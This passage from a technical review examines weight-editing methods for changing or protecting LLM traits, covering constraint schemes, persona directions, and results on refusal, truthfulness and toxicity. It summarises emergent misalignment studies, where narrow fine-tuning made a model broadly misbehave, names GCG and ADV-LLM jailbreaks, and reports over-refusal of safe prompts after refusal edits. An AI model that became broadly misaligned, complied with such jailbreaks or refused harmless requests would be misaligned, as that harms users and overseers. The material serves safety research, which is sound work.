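$A$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over the sample, the same kind of covariance matrix that AlphaEdit uses. $S$ is the average of $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the prediction with respect to the layer's output, so $S$ shows which output directions matter to the prediction. If a weight change reads input direction $i$ and writes output direction $j$, its curvature is the product of their eigenvalues, $\lambda_i^{\text{in}}\lambda_j^{\text{out}}$. CrispEdit blocks the change only if that product is large.

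Suppose an input direction is prominent in the sample, with an eigenvalue of 10, but predictions hardly depend on some output direction, with an eigenvalue of 0.001. The product is 0.01, which is below a cut-off of 0.1, so CrispEdit allows a change linking the two. AlphaEdit's projector blocks any update that acts on that input direction. A trait edit needs the freedom CrispEdit allows because it has to take effect on ordinary inputs.

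Ikram and colleagues prove that CrispEdit's exact constraint allows every update that AlphaEdit's exact constraint allows, because the predictions can't change if the layer's output doesn't. But both methods use approximate null spaces in practice, so which one is stricter depends on the cut-offs, and AlphaEdit's default is loose.

For the main test, they measured curvature on Wikipedia text and then fine-tuned five layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 edits, removing the high-curvature part of every training step. A judge model graded the edited models' free-form answers. The table gives the percentage of edits answered correctly, with and without an introductory line asking the model to answer the question. It also gives scores on instruction following (IFEval) and arithmetic (GSM8K). The unedited model scores 69.3 on IFEval and 73.5 on GSM8K.

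| Edits | Method | With introduction | Without | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| ZsRE | CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 67.9 | 76.0 |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
| CounterFact | CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 76.5 |
| WikiBigEdit | AlphaEdit | 72.9 | 73.9 | 61.6 | 58.0 |
| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit | 77.0 | 28.4 | 70.5 | 74.0 |

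CrispEdit preserved general ability far better. Its edits were less robust than the paper's summary suggests, since AlphaEdit did better on two of the three datasets without the introductory line. CrispEdit's ZsRE edits also lowered Qwen-2.5-1.5B's IFEval score from 48.3 to 32.8, so the protection may be weaker in small models.

CrispEdit preserves broad ability well but does poorly at preserving facts close to the edited ones. An appendix reports that it scored 55.2 on CounterFact's specificity measure, which checks those nearby facts, compared with 69.1 for AlphaEdit and 89.4 for the unedited model. This is the more important weakness for trait edits, where the other traits take the place of the nearby facts.

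The experiments on sample size help explain this. Without projection, the GSM8K score fell to 50.0 after the ZsRE edits, but with curvature from just 50 Wikipedia samples it stayed at 74.0. Fifty Wikipedia samples can't contain much grade-school arithmetic, so the projection is probably preventing a general breakdown rather than protecting arithmetic in particular. There's no reason to expect it to protect something as specific as warmth. Using more samples didn't help, and the share of successful edits fell from 78.4% with 500 samples to 69.9% with 100,000.

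On CounterFact, edits failed more often when the cut-off blocked too few or too many directions. When the blocked directions accounted for half of the total curvature, only 45.5% of edits worked and the GSM8K score was 43.5. At 90%, edit success rose to 79.4% and the GSM8K score to 76.5. At 99%, the GSM8K score was still 76.5, but edit success fell to 51.6%.

Token positions also mattered, at least in the version that makes edits in successive batches and protects the earlier ones. When Ikram and colleagues left the prompt tokens out of the curvature calculation for those earlier edits, success fell from 71.1% to 12%. The two runs also used different batch sizes, and the researchers aren't sure what caused the drop, but the result is a reason to record whole conversations, not just the replies.

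Ikram and colleagues suggest adapting a model's response style to a user as future work. To protect the rest of the model's character during such an edit, CrispEdit would need a loss that rises when the character changes. Wikipedia text doesn't provide one, because a change from warm to cold replies might barely affect how well the model predicts that text. CrispEdit would then treat the change as safe.

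Using the model's own replies as the sample would fix that, but those replies also contain the trait the editor wants to change. Pairs of replies might work better. If two replies are equally candid and differ only in warmth, a loss on the model's preference between them should be much more sensitive to changes in warmth than in candour. Hunter and colleagues already have paired replies that are high and low in each trait, though the pairs would need to be matched on everything else. The approximation also assumes small weight changes, and a large shift in personality might need bigger ones.

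### Fora: protecting what one capability uses

Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, stay with activations but narrow the sample to a single capability. They run 500–1,000 inputs for that capability through the model, without needing correct answers, and find the 16 directions $Q$ that each layer's inputs use most. Fine-tuning then learns an update of the form

$$\Delta = P_U\,M\,P_Q,\qquad P_Q = I - QQ^\top$$

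$M$ is an ordinary trainable matrix. $P_Q$ keeps the update from responding to inputs along the capability's directions, and $P_U$ keeps it from changing outputs along the directions where the original weights are strongest. The full method also adds a small term that rescales weaker directions of the original weights, but this term made almost no difference to the results.

The main comparison is with a mask taken from the weights. Many fine-tuning methods protect the input directions to which a weight matrix responds most strongly. Zhou and Xie argue that these directions are an average over everything the model has learned, and may not be the ones that a particular task, such as translation, depends on. They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B by swapping one mask for the other, with the rest of the update unchanged, and measured translation by perplexity, where lower is better.

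| Preserved ability | New task | Before | No protection | Mask from weights | Mask from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (perplexity) | COGS (sentence meaning) | 4.35 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.39 |
| Translation (perplexity) | GSM8K | 4.35 | 4.40 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
| GSM8K (% correct) | Translation | 49.70 | 47.43 | 47.05 | 48.84 |

The mask from the weights did no better than no protection. The differences are small in the last two rows, but in the first row the mask from activations gave the lower perplexity in all five repeated runs.

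It's less clear whether the protection is specific to the capability. Retention of GSM8K stayed about the same whether Zhou and Xie protected 4 directions or 64. The few strongest directions in a layer's inputs may be common to nearly all text, in which case a mask built from translation would protect arithmetic just as well. Zhou and Xie reversed the two tasks to show that $Q$ doesn't merely encode translation, but they didn't test whether one ability's mask would protect the other. They plan a comparison with random directions.

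The advantage over weights may not be general either. *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared several subspaces for constraining fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B. The strongest input directions of the original weights gave the best balance between performance on the new task and on other tasks, while constraining only the second MLP matrices was ineffective. An editor who fine-tunes a whole model for a trait would therefore have to constrain more than those matrices. This isn't evidence against AlphaEdit, which changes no other matrices.

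To protect a character, Fora would need a $Q$ for each trait and a way to combine them. Twenty-four traits at 16 directions each would take up at most 384 directions out of thousands, so space isn't the main obstacle. Zhou and Xie suggest placing the sets of directions side by side in one projector, but their formula is a true projector only if the sets are at right angles to each other. If traits shared directions, Fora would also have to remove the duplicates.

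The harder problem is finding directions specific to warmth. The strongest directions in a set of warm conversations would mostly be common to conversations in general, and blocking them would also block the candour edit. Comparing warm and cold replies to the same prompts would isolate warmth better.

Even then, $P_Q$ would only stop the update from responding to warmth. An update triggered by something else, such as a user's request for feedback, could still make the reply colder. $P_U$ limits what the update writes, but its directions come from the weights, which were a poor source of directions on the input side. Keeping the model warm would require finding the output directions that carry warmth and stopping the edit from writing into them.

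## Limiting what the update writes instead of which inputs trigger it

An editor who knows which directions in a layer's output carry warmth can stop a candour edit from writing along them. Let the columns of a matrix $U$ be those directions, each of length one and all at right angles to each other. The editor then replaces the update $\Delta$ with

$$(I-UU^\top)\,\Delta$$

This is an *output-side constraint*. AlphaEdit's $\Delta P$ is an *input-side constraint*, because $P$ multiplies the key before the update acts on it. It limits which inputs trigger the update, but a key that gets through can move the output in any direction. With the output-side version, every key can trigger the update, but the resulting change never has a component along the protected directions. For any key $k$,

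$$U^\top(I-UU^\top)\,\Delta k = 0$$

Limiting what the update writes suits a trait that should change on every prompt. An input-side constraint freezes the layer's whole output on a preserved prompt, whereas an output-side constraint only stops the edit from adding or subtracting a protected trait, such as warmth. The editor then has to separate the trait being changed from the protected one, instead of separating the prompts to edit from the prompts to preserve.

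No permitted update can produce the part of the desired change $R$ that lies along $U$, so the editor can remove that part from $R$ and then use the closed-form solutions given earlier. An update of the form $(I-UU^\top)\Delta P$ satisfies both this constraint and the input constraint. Fora uses this form, although it takes its output directions from the original weights.

The guarantee covers only what the edited matrix adds to the hidden state. Later layers receive the changed hidden state and can turn that change into a shift along $U$.

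### What it costs to protect a direction

Suppose the direction for candour has length one and a cosine of 0.6 with the direction for warmth. Removing the warmth component leaves a vector of length

$$\sqrt{1-0.6^2}=0.8$$

The remaining vector no longer points exactly along candour, and its component in that direction is only 0.64. To move the hidden state as far towards candour as before, the editor has to scale the vector up to 1.25 times the length of the original.

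If several protected directions are at right angles to each other, the remaining length is $\sqrt{1-c_1^2-\dots-c_m^2}$, where each $c_i$ is the target's cosine with one of them. Ten such directions with a cosine of 0.3 each would leave only 0.32 of the length. Protecting a whole character could therefore remove most of the target direction, even if no single trait overlaps much with it.

### Weight edits that erase an output subspace

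The closest published weight edits reverse the roles. They put the unwanted trait in $U$ and erase it from the original matrix, replacing $W$ with $(I-UU^\top)W$. The update is then $-UU^\top W$, which writes only along the unwanted directions, so it leaves everything at right angles to them alone. (Steer2Edit, covered in the next section, writes along a single direction.)

ProFS does this for toxicity by removing a toxic subspace from the MLP output matrices. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li et al., 2026) surveys 27 papers on methods that change a model's behaviour without training, and ProFS is the only one that edits weights. The survey lists a toxicity dataset and seven general-ability datasets for ProFS's original evaluation, but no tests of bias, truthfulness or robustness, where side effects on other dispositions would be most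 likely to show.

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) provides a better test because it tried to erase one signal while keeping a closely related one. The goal was for Llama models to stop favoring "he" for a salesperson but keep using "he" for a king. One set of prompts put 219 professions into sentences such as "The salesperson laughed because", after which the model's next word is usually a pronoun. Another set used 13 pairs of words with a factual gender, such as "king" and "queen".

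Their first method, DAMA-LEACE, changes the second MLP matrix to

$$W' = (I - M^{+}QM)\,W$$

The matrix $M$ rescales the layer's outputs so that they vary equally in every direction. $Q$ projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with the stereotype, and $M^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Without the rescaling, the edit would be the plain projection $(I-UU^\top)W$. Limisiewicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, this edit removes the correlation with the smallest possible squared change to the outputs. The number of directions to erase comes from the data, whereas the older DAMA method required choosing it in advance.

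The second method, 2DAMA, spares directions that carry much more factual gender than stereotype. Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that erasing the stereotype leaves factual gender intact if the two signals occupy orthogonal subspaces and are independent given the model's representation. They consider the independence condition unlikely to hold in practice, so 2DAMA uses a threshold instead, which does not guarantee that factual gender stays intact.

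In the 12 edited layers of Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA erased 98.9–99.6% of the stereotype signal per layer, but also 54.0–69.4% of the factual gender signal. It erased 304 to 782 directions per layer and spared only 12 to 22. The factual loss is partly due to a strict threshold, chosen because the main aim was to reduce stereotyping.

To measure behaviour, they tested professions that they had not used for the edit. They fitted the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" to human ratings of how stereotypically and how factually gendered each word is. The table gives the two fitted weights, along with perplexity (lower is better) and accuracy on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions. (The paper labels the higher-scoring ARC column as the harder part, which looks like a mix-up.)

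| Model | Version | Stereotype | Factual gender | Perplexity | ARC, easier part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Unedited | 0.234 | 0.311 | 21.28 | 70.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | DAMA-LEACE | 0.118 | 0.171 | 23.81 | 68.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 23.66 | 67.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | Unedited | 0.244 | 0.322 | 19.68 | 72.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | DAMA-LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 19.67 | 71.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 19.90 | 71.2 |
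| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | 0.262 | 0.333 | – | 67.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA-LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 | – | 63.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | – | 63.5 |

The models mostly kept their general ability, with the largest losses on Llama 3 8B. The edits were less selective than the method's name suggests. 2DAMA cut the influence of stereotypes by 51% and the influence of factual gender by 36% on Llama 2 13B, and by 45% and 40% respectively on the 7B model.

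Erasing about 99% of the stereotype signal from the edited matrices' output only halved the signal's influence on the pronouns. The remaining influence presumably reaches the model's output through attention and the unedited layers. An output-side constraint has the same limitation, because it controls only the edited matrices.

Losing factual gender also made translation less even in its accuracy for men and women. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R 13B, a translation model, and measured how much more accurately it inflected professions for men than for women. In Czech, the gap rose from 2.1 points before editing to 17.7 after DAMA-LEACE. Raising 2DAMA's threshold to spare more of the factual signal reduced the gap to 7.2 points, but the model then relied on stereotypes slightly more than after DAMA-LEACE.

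### How far apart trait directions are

Stereotype and factual gender are unusually close. For personality, most of the evidence comes from *steering vectors*, which are directions in a model's activations that raise or lower a behaviour when added to the hidden state. A steering vector is usually computed as a difference between mean activations.

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extracted ten of these vectors, one for the high end and one for the low end of each Big Five trait. Each vector is the average hidden state under prompts that encourage the trait minus the average under prompts that suppress it. The paper describes the vectors as approximately orthogonal, but some pairs are far from orthogonal. The cosine is 0.751 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.635 between "outgoing" and "careless", and 0.601 between "nervous" and "careless". Removing the "dependable" component from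 an edit along the "calm" vector, to protect dependability, would leave 66% of the edit's length.

They checked how much the overlap matters by steering with the "nervous" vector alone. At the highest strength, the nervousness score rose from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100 and the carelessness score rose from 2.8 to 18.2. The unintended increase in carelessness was 18% as large as the increase in nervousness. At half that strength, it was 24% as large.

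Even so, the spillover seems smaller than the cosine would imply. At the lower strength, the "careless" vector itself raised carelessness by 81.0 points. If the score rose in proportion and the vectors were equally long, a cosine of 0.6 would predict a side effect of nearly 50 points, but Feng and colleagues measured 7.7. Protecting the "careless" direction would shorten the edit by a fifth to prevent a fairly small change in behaviour.

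*Activation-Space Personality Steering* concludes that the Big Five traits occupy a shared low-rank subspace, but its results show hardly any compression. Five directions can span at most five dimensions, however many the hidden state has, and by the paper's cosines it takes four to hold 95% of the directions' squared length. The finding is therefore weaker evidence against an output-side constraint than it sounds.

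The strongest overlap among those cosines is 0.682, between openness and extraversion, and the weakest is 0.036, between extraversion and conscientiousness. From the cosines, we can estimate that removing the other four directions from each trait vector would leave 65% of its length for openness, 67% for extraversion, 72% for neuroticism, 81% for agreeableness and 83% for conscientiousness. As described earlier, steering with fully orthogonal vectors was much weaker than these modest losses would suggest. The paper suggests that the shared components help the model produce coherent text, so the remaining length overestimates the remaining effect.

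*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) measured the remaining effect directly, using traits that models reported about themselves. When the researchers removed the directions for one other group of self-reports at a time, steering towards Big Five profiles kept an average of 76% of its effect, and steering attitudes to risk kept 72%. However, an effect that survived each removal could still depend on the other groups' directions combined, because many small overlaps can add up. The same problem would affect any edit that tried to protect a whole character.

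Some traits may be hard to change separately. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), all five steering vectors mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration each changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations, but changed their own targets by only 0.52 and 0.40. An edit that raised persistence while protecting autonomy might therefore have little effect. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), by contrast, found several nearly orthogonal directions for the Big Five. The results differ partly because the papers studied different traits, so a result for extraversion may not carry over to how readily a model acts on its own.

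The training examples can also make traits look more alike than they are. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy, but its data contained hardly any replies that were warm without being sycophantic. Making the vectors orthogonal reduced the interference but didn't remove it. A "warmth" direction learned from such data would partly represent sycophancy, so protecting it would block some of the changes needed to make the model more candid.

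One direction per trait may not be enough. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, trained a classifier to detect whether a prompt contained a persona, removed the direction it used, and repeated this until detection fell to chance. This took several rounds, so $U$ might need several columns for each trait. However, their personas were mostly styles and identities, such as using emoji or answering in Chinese. The persona closest to a safety disposition was refusal, and scaling its subspace had no statistically significant effect on either model.

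### Dispositions that change without a direct write

Even a well-chosen $U$ may not protect a trait. The main evidence is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples spills over severely into the rest of its character and makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. For instance, a model trained on bad medical advice might start recommending crimes.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, first looked for the directions that carry this change in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference between the hidden states reflected the prompt's description of the speaker.

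These directions do matter for the disposition. When Nadaf removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. (The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked more than broad misalignment.)

The next test applied an output-side constraint to weight changes that had already caused misalignment. Nadaf took three published fine-tunes, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and calculated the change $\Delta W$ that each had made to the MLP and attention output matrices. With the persona directions from three layers as the columns of $U$, Nadaf split each change into two parts:

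$$\Delta W = UU^\top\Delta W + (I-UU^\top)\Delta W$$

The first part is the persona component, and Nadaf deleted it. The second is what an output-side constraint would have allowed.

Nadaf measured the disposition toward broad misalignment by comparing the log-probabilities of a misaligned and an aligned answer to each of 75 unrelated prompts. Deleting the persona component didn't selectively reduce broad misalignment in any of the three models. Where anything clearly changed, the narrow behaviour fell more than broad misalignment did.

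This is because the persona component made up only 0.3% of the weight change. In a hidden state with 5,120 dimensions, twelve random directions (the most that $U$ contained) would be expected to hold about 0.2% of the change's squared size. The fine-tunes therefore hardly wrote along the persona directions. They must have changed the hidden state in other ways, which the rest of the model turned into a different persona.

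This is a serious problem for someone trying to protect a model's character, because fine-tunes that changed the character drastically would have come within 0.3% of satisfying the constraint without anyone imposing it.

Nadaf also applied the constraint during training by removing the persona directions from the gradient of the output matrices at each step. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the constraint. This result is more convincing because a judge model graded the answers and because the experiment tested the constraint as someone editing a model would use it.

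A further edit erased the persona directions from six output matrices of the original model, much as ProFS erases toxicity. Nadaf then added the main persona direction back into the hidden state, and misalignment appeared at the same steering strength as in the unedited model. There was little reason to expect a higher threshold, because the edit changed what the six matrices write, not how later layers respond to the direction. The more informative finding is that the reckless and careful prompts still produced almost the same directions in the edited model. The unedited layers could supply what the six matrices no longer wrote.

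Even when two directions are nearly at right angles, erasing one can affect the behaviour associated with the other. Nadaf extracted a direction for being misaligned and removed whatever it shared with the directions for portraying a villain on request, which left about 99% of it. Erasing this remainder from the six matrices lowered the model's ability to portray a bad character by 0.460 on the log-probability measure and misalignment by only 0.233. The difference isn't statistically reliable, but there was no sign that the edit affected misalignment selectively.

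There are several limits to this evidence:

- It comes from one 14-billion-parameter model and one fine-tuning method.
- The edits made after training have no graded answers behind them, only log-probabilities. In two of the three models, deleting a random component of the same size also changed the broad measure.
- All of these edits assume that the directions in which a disposition shows in the hidden state are also the right ones to block in the weights. Nadaf suggests calculating instead which weight changes would move the hidden state along a persona direction, which takes one backward pass per prompt, but hasn't tried it.
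- The fine-tunes changed many layers, while AlphaEdit changes five at most in LLaMA3, so a small edit may have fewer indirect routes.

The choice of directions seems to matter. Nadaf used the weight changes of the three published fine-tunes, instead of activations, to find eight output directions they had in common. In a new fine-tune on bad advice, 17.1% of the output-side change lay in these directions, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Blocking them during training lowered the misalignment measure by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for eight random directions. But the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model lost much of its ability to portray a bad character when asked.

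Someone editing a model could try the same approach to preserve its warmth, taking $U$ from weight changes known to alter warmth instead of from warm and cold activations. The public adapters from Persona Cartography would provide such changes for the Big Five personality traits. Testing this would require grading the edited model's replies for warmth, because they can turn cold even when the projection meets its condition exactly.

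## Direct tests on refusal, truthfulness and toxicity

Two published experiments have applied AlphaEdit's constraint to dispositions like these. In one, edits meant to strengthen refusal and truthfulness had almost no effect, while edits in the other greatly reduced toxic and biased text. Neither experiment has a reported run without the constraint, so it is unclear how much the constraint contributed to either result.

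### A null result on refusal and truthfulness

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the null result, using an adapted AlphaEdit as a baseline for its own method. To make LLaMA-2-7B-Chat refuse more harmful requests, the researchers took the edit keys $K_1$ from harmful prompts and the value vectors $V_1$ from the MLP's outputs during refusals. The preserved set $K_0$ came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They applied AlphaEdit's formula, with the size penalty fixed at 1, to a single MLP layer a third of the way up the model.

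The refusal tests used harmful requests disguised by two jailbreak attacks. GCG searches for a string of text that makes the model comply, and ADV-LLM trains a language model to write such strings. The truthfulness test used TruthfulQA and checked whether LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct gave a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. Utility is average accuracy on arithmetic, programming and common-sense questions. All scores are percentages.

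| Target | Version | Target score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Unedited | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| Refusal | AlphaEdit | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| Refusal | Steer2Edit | 88.2 | 28.0 |
| Truthfulness | Unedited | 40.3 | 65.8 |
| Truthfulness | AlphaEdit | 39.9 | 66.3 |
| Truthfulness | Steer2Edit | 53.1 | 62.7 |

AlphaEdit kept utility almost unchanged, but so would an edit that does nothing.

### How Steer2Edit works

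Steer2Edit starts from a steering vector $v$ for each attention and MLP block, calculated from the block's outputs on responses that do and don't show the behaviour. It treats every attention head and every MLP neuron as a separate component with its own weights $W_i$, and adds

$$\Delta W_i = s_i\,\hat v\,\hat k_i^\top,\qquad \hat k_i = \frac{W_i^\top v}{\|W_i^\top v\|}$$

Here $\hat v$ is the steering vector $v$ scaled to length one, and the update can write only along this direction. The direction $\hat k_i$ makes the update respond to inputs on which the component already writes along $v$. The strength $s_i$ depends on the cosine between $v$ and the component's average output. The update strengthens components that support the behaviour, weakens those that oppose it, and leaves those with a cosine near zero unchanged.

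This restricts the output side tightly but uses no preserved set. When Sun and colleagues replaced $\hat k_i$ with the component's average input, so that the edit responded to almost everything, refusal on LLaMA-2 stayed at 87.9% but utility fell to 21.8%. For truthfulness on LLaMA-3, the same replacement cut utility from 62.7% to 25.3%. It made no real difference on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Limiting which inputs trigger a disposition edit can therefore protect utility, although Steer2Edit derives those inputs from the model's own weights instead of from a preserved set.

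The refusal edit reduced LLaMA-2's utility by about a fifth. It also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, raising its refusal rate from 60.1% to 66.4% on about 1,000 safe prompts that look risky. Ordinary activation steering had to refuse 76.0% of the safe prompts to reach 80.1% refusal on the harmful ones, so Steer2Edit was much more selective.

The truthfulness gain is harder to interpret. In another ablation, editing every component reduced LLaMA-3 to zero on all three utility tests, yet the model scored 57.95% on TruthfulQA, higher than with Steer2Edit. Two variants on Gemma-2-2B got exactly the same score, which suggests that a model gets 57.95% by following some fixed answer pattern. The unedited LLaMA-3 scores below 50% because the false answers are plausible, so an edit could raise the score by weakening the model's preferences between answers. Steer2Edit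 kept most of LLaMA-3's utility, so it didn't break the model, but some of its 12.8-point gain could still have come from weaker preferences.

### Whether the constraint caused the null result

Sun and colleagues conclude that null-space constraints are "too restrictive for behavioral control". They also say that editing one MLP layer is too local for a behaviour spread across the network. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

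Sun and colleagues don't report the threshold $\tau$, the number of harmful or Alpaca prompts, or the tokens at which they recorded keys. These details determine how restrictive the projector was. If they took one key from each of 1,000 Alpaca prompts, the edit could still have used at least 10,008 of the 11,008 input directions in LLaMA-2-7B's MLP. If they recorded every token and used a very low threshold, it might have had hardly any directions left. The size penalty could also have made the edit too weak, since Yang and colleagues found that it affects fact edits more than the default projector does.

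**The edit may have been in the wrong place.** Sun and colleagues found that a few attention heads, mostly in later layers, account for most of Steer2Edit's effect on refusal. Attention heads also mattered most for truthfulness. When they allowed Steer2Edit to change only MLP neurons, in any layer and with no null-space constraint, refusal improved much less and utility fell sooner. An edit to one MLP layer might therefore well have failed even without the null-space projector.

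*From Detection to Refusal* (2026), which shares two authors with *Steer2Edit*, also suggests that attention is important for refusal. Its method permanently scales up attention heads that detect harmful requests and heads that produce refusals. In some models, it also scales certain MLP neurons. The edited models were safer than the originals even when the researchers generated new GCG attacks against the edited weights.

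MLP edits can work, though. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *EVA*, edit the same MLP matrix as AlphaEdit, linking keys from harmful words to value vectors that produce a refusal. They report far fewer successful jailbreaks with almost no loss on general reasoning tasks. *LLM-VA* (2026) also edits this matrix, using a closed-form update in several selected layers to make the model's decision to answer depend on its assessment of the request's safety. Neither method needs to edit attention heads, so the choice of an MLP layer is probably not the whole explanation.

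**The value vectors may have been too weak**, which seems to me the most neglected possibility. AlphaEdit normally uses gradient descent to find a value vector that makes the model give the new answer. EVA also optimises its value vectors, raising the probability of refusal while keeping the model's predictions on harmless requests close to what they were. Sun and colleagues instead copied the outputs that one MLP layer produced during refusals. Even a perfect edit would only have made that layer behave as it does during a refusal, and nobody checked whether this is enough to make the model refuse. The keys also came from prompts and the value vectors from responses, so the edit was meant to make the layer treat a word in the request like a word in the reply.

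The result is therefore weak evidence against the constraint. It would also be surprising if the result demonstrated the overlap problem, because refusal should be one of the easier dispositions to separate from ordinary inputs. The truthfulness result is even harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues don't say which prompts supplied the edit keys or the preserved set.

Two quick checks would help explain why refusal stayed near 50%. The first is to repeat the experiment with $P$ set to the identity matrix. If refusal still stays near 50%, the projector did not block the edit. The second is to insert the chosen value vectors directly into the layer's output while the model reads a jailbreak prompt. If the model still complies, no edit to that layer with those value vectors would have worked.

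### FORGE's repairs to toxic text

FORGE provides the main positive result. It makes repairing a toxic passage similar to editing a fact, by finding one responsible token and choosing a harmless replacement. Hsu and colleagues then tried two ways of editing the weights, using the same procedure to find the problem and check the repair.

The first is adapted from AlphaEdit. It changes MLP layers between about 28% and 67% of the way up the model, moving the value vector at the chosen position towards the harmless token. A projector computed from neutral text protects other inputs, and the method caches each repaired key to limit how much later edits disturb it.

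The second uses explicit constraints and edits the model's final matrix $W$, which converts the last hidden state $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Nothing nonlinear happens to the scores afterwards, so the requirement that a harmless token $j$ beat a toxic token $t$ by some margin $m$ is exactly linear in the weights:

$$(W_j - W_t)^\top h \ge m$$

Here $W_j$ and $W_t$ are the rows for the two tokens. Similar constraints keep the model's original top choice ahead at protected positions, including positions from 50 neutral prompts and from earlier repairs. The method then finds the smallest change, within a limited set of directions, that satisfies all the constraints. This guarantees the specified token choices, while the null-space version offers only general protection for inputs that resemble its neutral text.

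After either kind of edit, FORGE regenerates the whole continuation. It keeps the edit unless the toxicity score has risen by more than 0.02, then moves on to the next toxic passage.

Hsu and colleagues repaired each model using about 40 prompts on gender and sex, then tested it on 1,886 other prompts from the same dataset, HolisticBias. They measured bias by adding up how far each demographic group's average toxicity was from the overall average. The table shows the reductions in bias and toxicity and the increase in perplexity on Wikipedia text. A larger increase in perplexity means more damage to general language modelling.

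| Model | Null-space: bias / toxicity | Null-space: perplexity | Constraints: bias / toxicity | Constraints: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −94.1% / −91.4% | +3.1% | −72.3% / −70.9% | +7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −77.5% / −71.6% | +0.4% | −79.0% / −75.5% | +6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −77.8% / −70.5% | +0.1% | −87.9% / −90.1% | +6.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −99.5% / −88.0% | +20.0% | −80.0% / −87.3% | +20.4% |
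| Llama-3.2-3B | −98.7% / −93.7% | +10.5% | −70.4% / −75.9% | +11.9% |

These large effects are hard to reconcile with the idea that a null-space constraint rules out any change in disposition. Full fine-tuning did worse, and it ruined all five models when there was no limit on perplexity. When Hsu and colleagues stopped it early on GPT-2, it reduced bias by 82.6% but still raised perplexity by 22.9%.

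FORGE's filter for bad edits, which I earlier credited with part of FORGE's success, may have done little in at least one case. On GPT-2, it rejected only one of the 17 edits that the constraint-based version tried. There are no such counts for the null-space version.

The test prompts were new but probably similar to the repair prompts. HolisticBias builds its sentences by putting descriptions of people into templates, so many prompts share most of their wording. The constraint-based version had to edit GPT-2 for only nine of the repair prompts, and those edits reduced bias by 72.3% across the whole test set. The edits generalised well within one kind of prompt, but this result doesn't show how they affect toxicity in an argument about politics or a piece of fiction.

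### What FORGE preserved, and why

The null-space version raised perplexity less than the constraint-based version on all five models, even though it changed the weights more. Its edits were 6.7–10.1% of the size of the original weights, compared with 2.1–9.2% for the other version. Hsu and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to the projection. But the two versions also edit different matrices, and changing the final matrix affects token scores directly, so edits there may be more likely to raise perplexity. A null-space run without the projector would have shown whether the projection was responsible.

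The location of the edit also affected how well the repairs worked. Hsu and colleagues switched off MLP layers one at a time and measured how much toxicity fell. In Llama-3.2-1B, the layer most responsible for toxicity was 67% of the way up, at the edge of the range that the null-space version edits, and that version reduced bias more than editing the final matrix did. In Qwen2.5-3B, the most responsible layers were more than 90% of the way up, and editing the final matrix worked better. This comparison covers only two models, but it suggests that the single early layer in Sun and colleagues' experiment was a poor choice.

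Hsu and colleagues say that the null-space version's protection depends on how representative its neutral text is, but they don't report how much text they used or where they set the threshold. *Moir* (2026) tested the choice of text for fact edits, running AlphaEdit with a covariance matrix from either WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or the paper's own corpus. On Qwen3, a combined score for general abilities was about 0.20 with WikiText and 0.60 with the other corpus. With WikiText, arithmetic and programming scores fell almost to zero. The choice made little difference on OLMo2 and Llama3, so a corpus that works on one model can fail badly on another.

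Perplexity is also a narrow measure of side effects, since a model could stop discussing gender and still predict Wikipedia text well. Hsu and colleagues didn't test whether the repaired models became less truthful, refused harmless requests more often or lost reasoning ability.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the null-space repair cut average toxicity about eightfold and the bias score more than 200-fold, so nearly every group received the same toxicity score. The model may now treat the groups fairly, or it may write almost the same bland or broken continuation whichever group the prompt mentions. The second possibility is a reason to examine the text itself, but the paper reports no measure of repetition or coherence in the repaired continuations.

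### Whether repairs last

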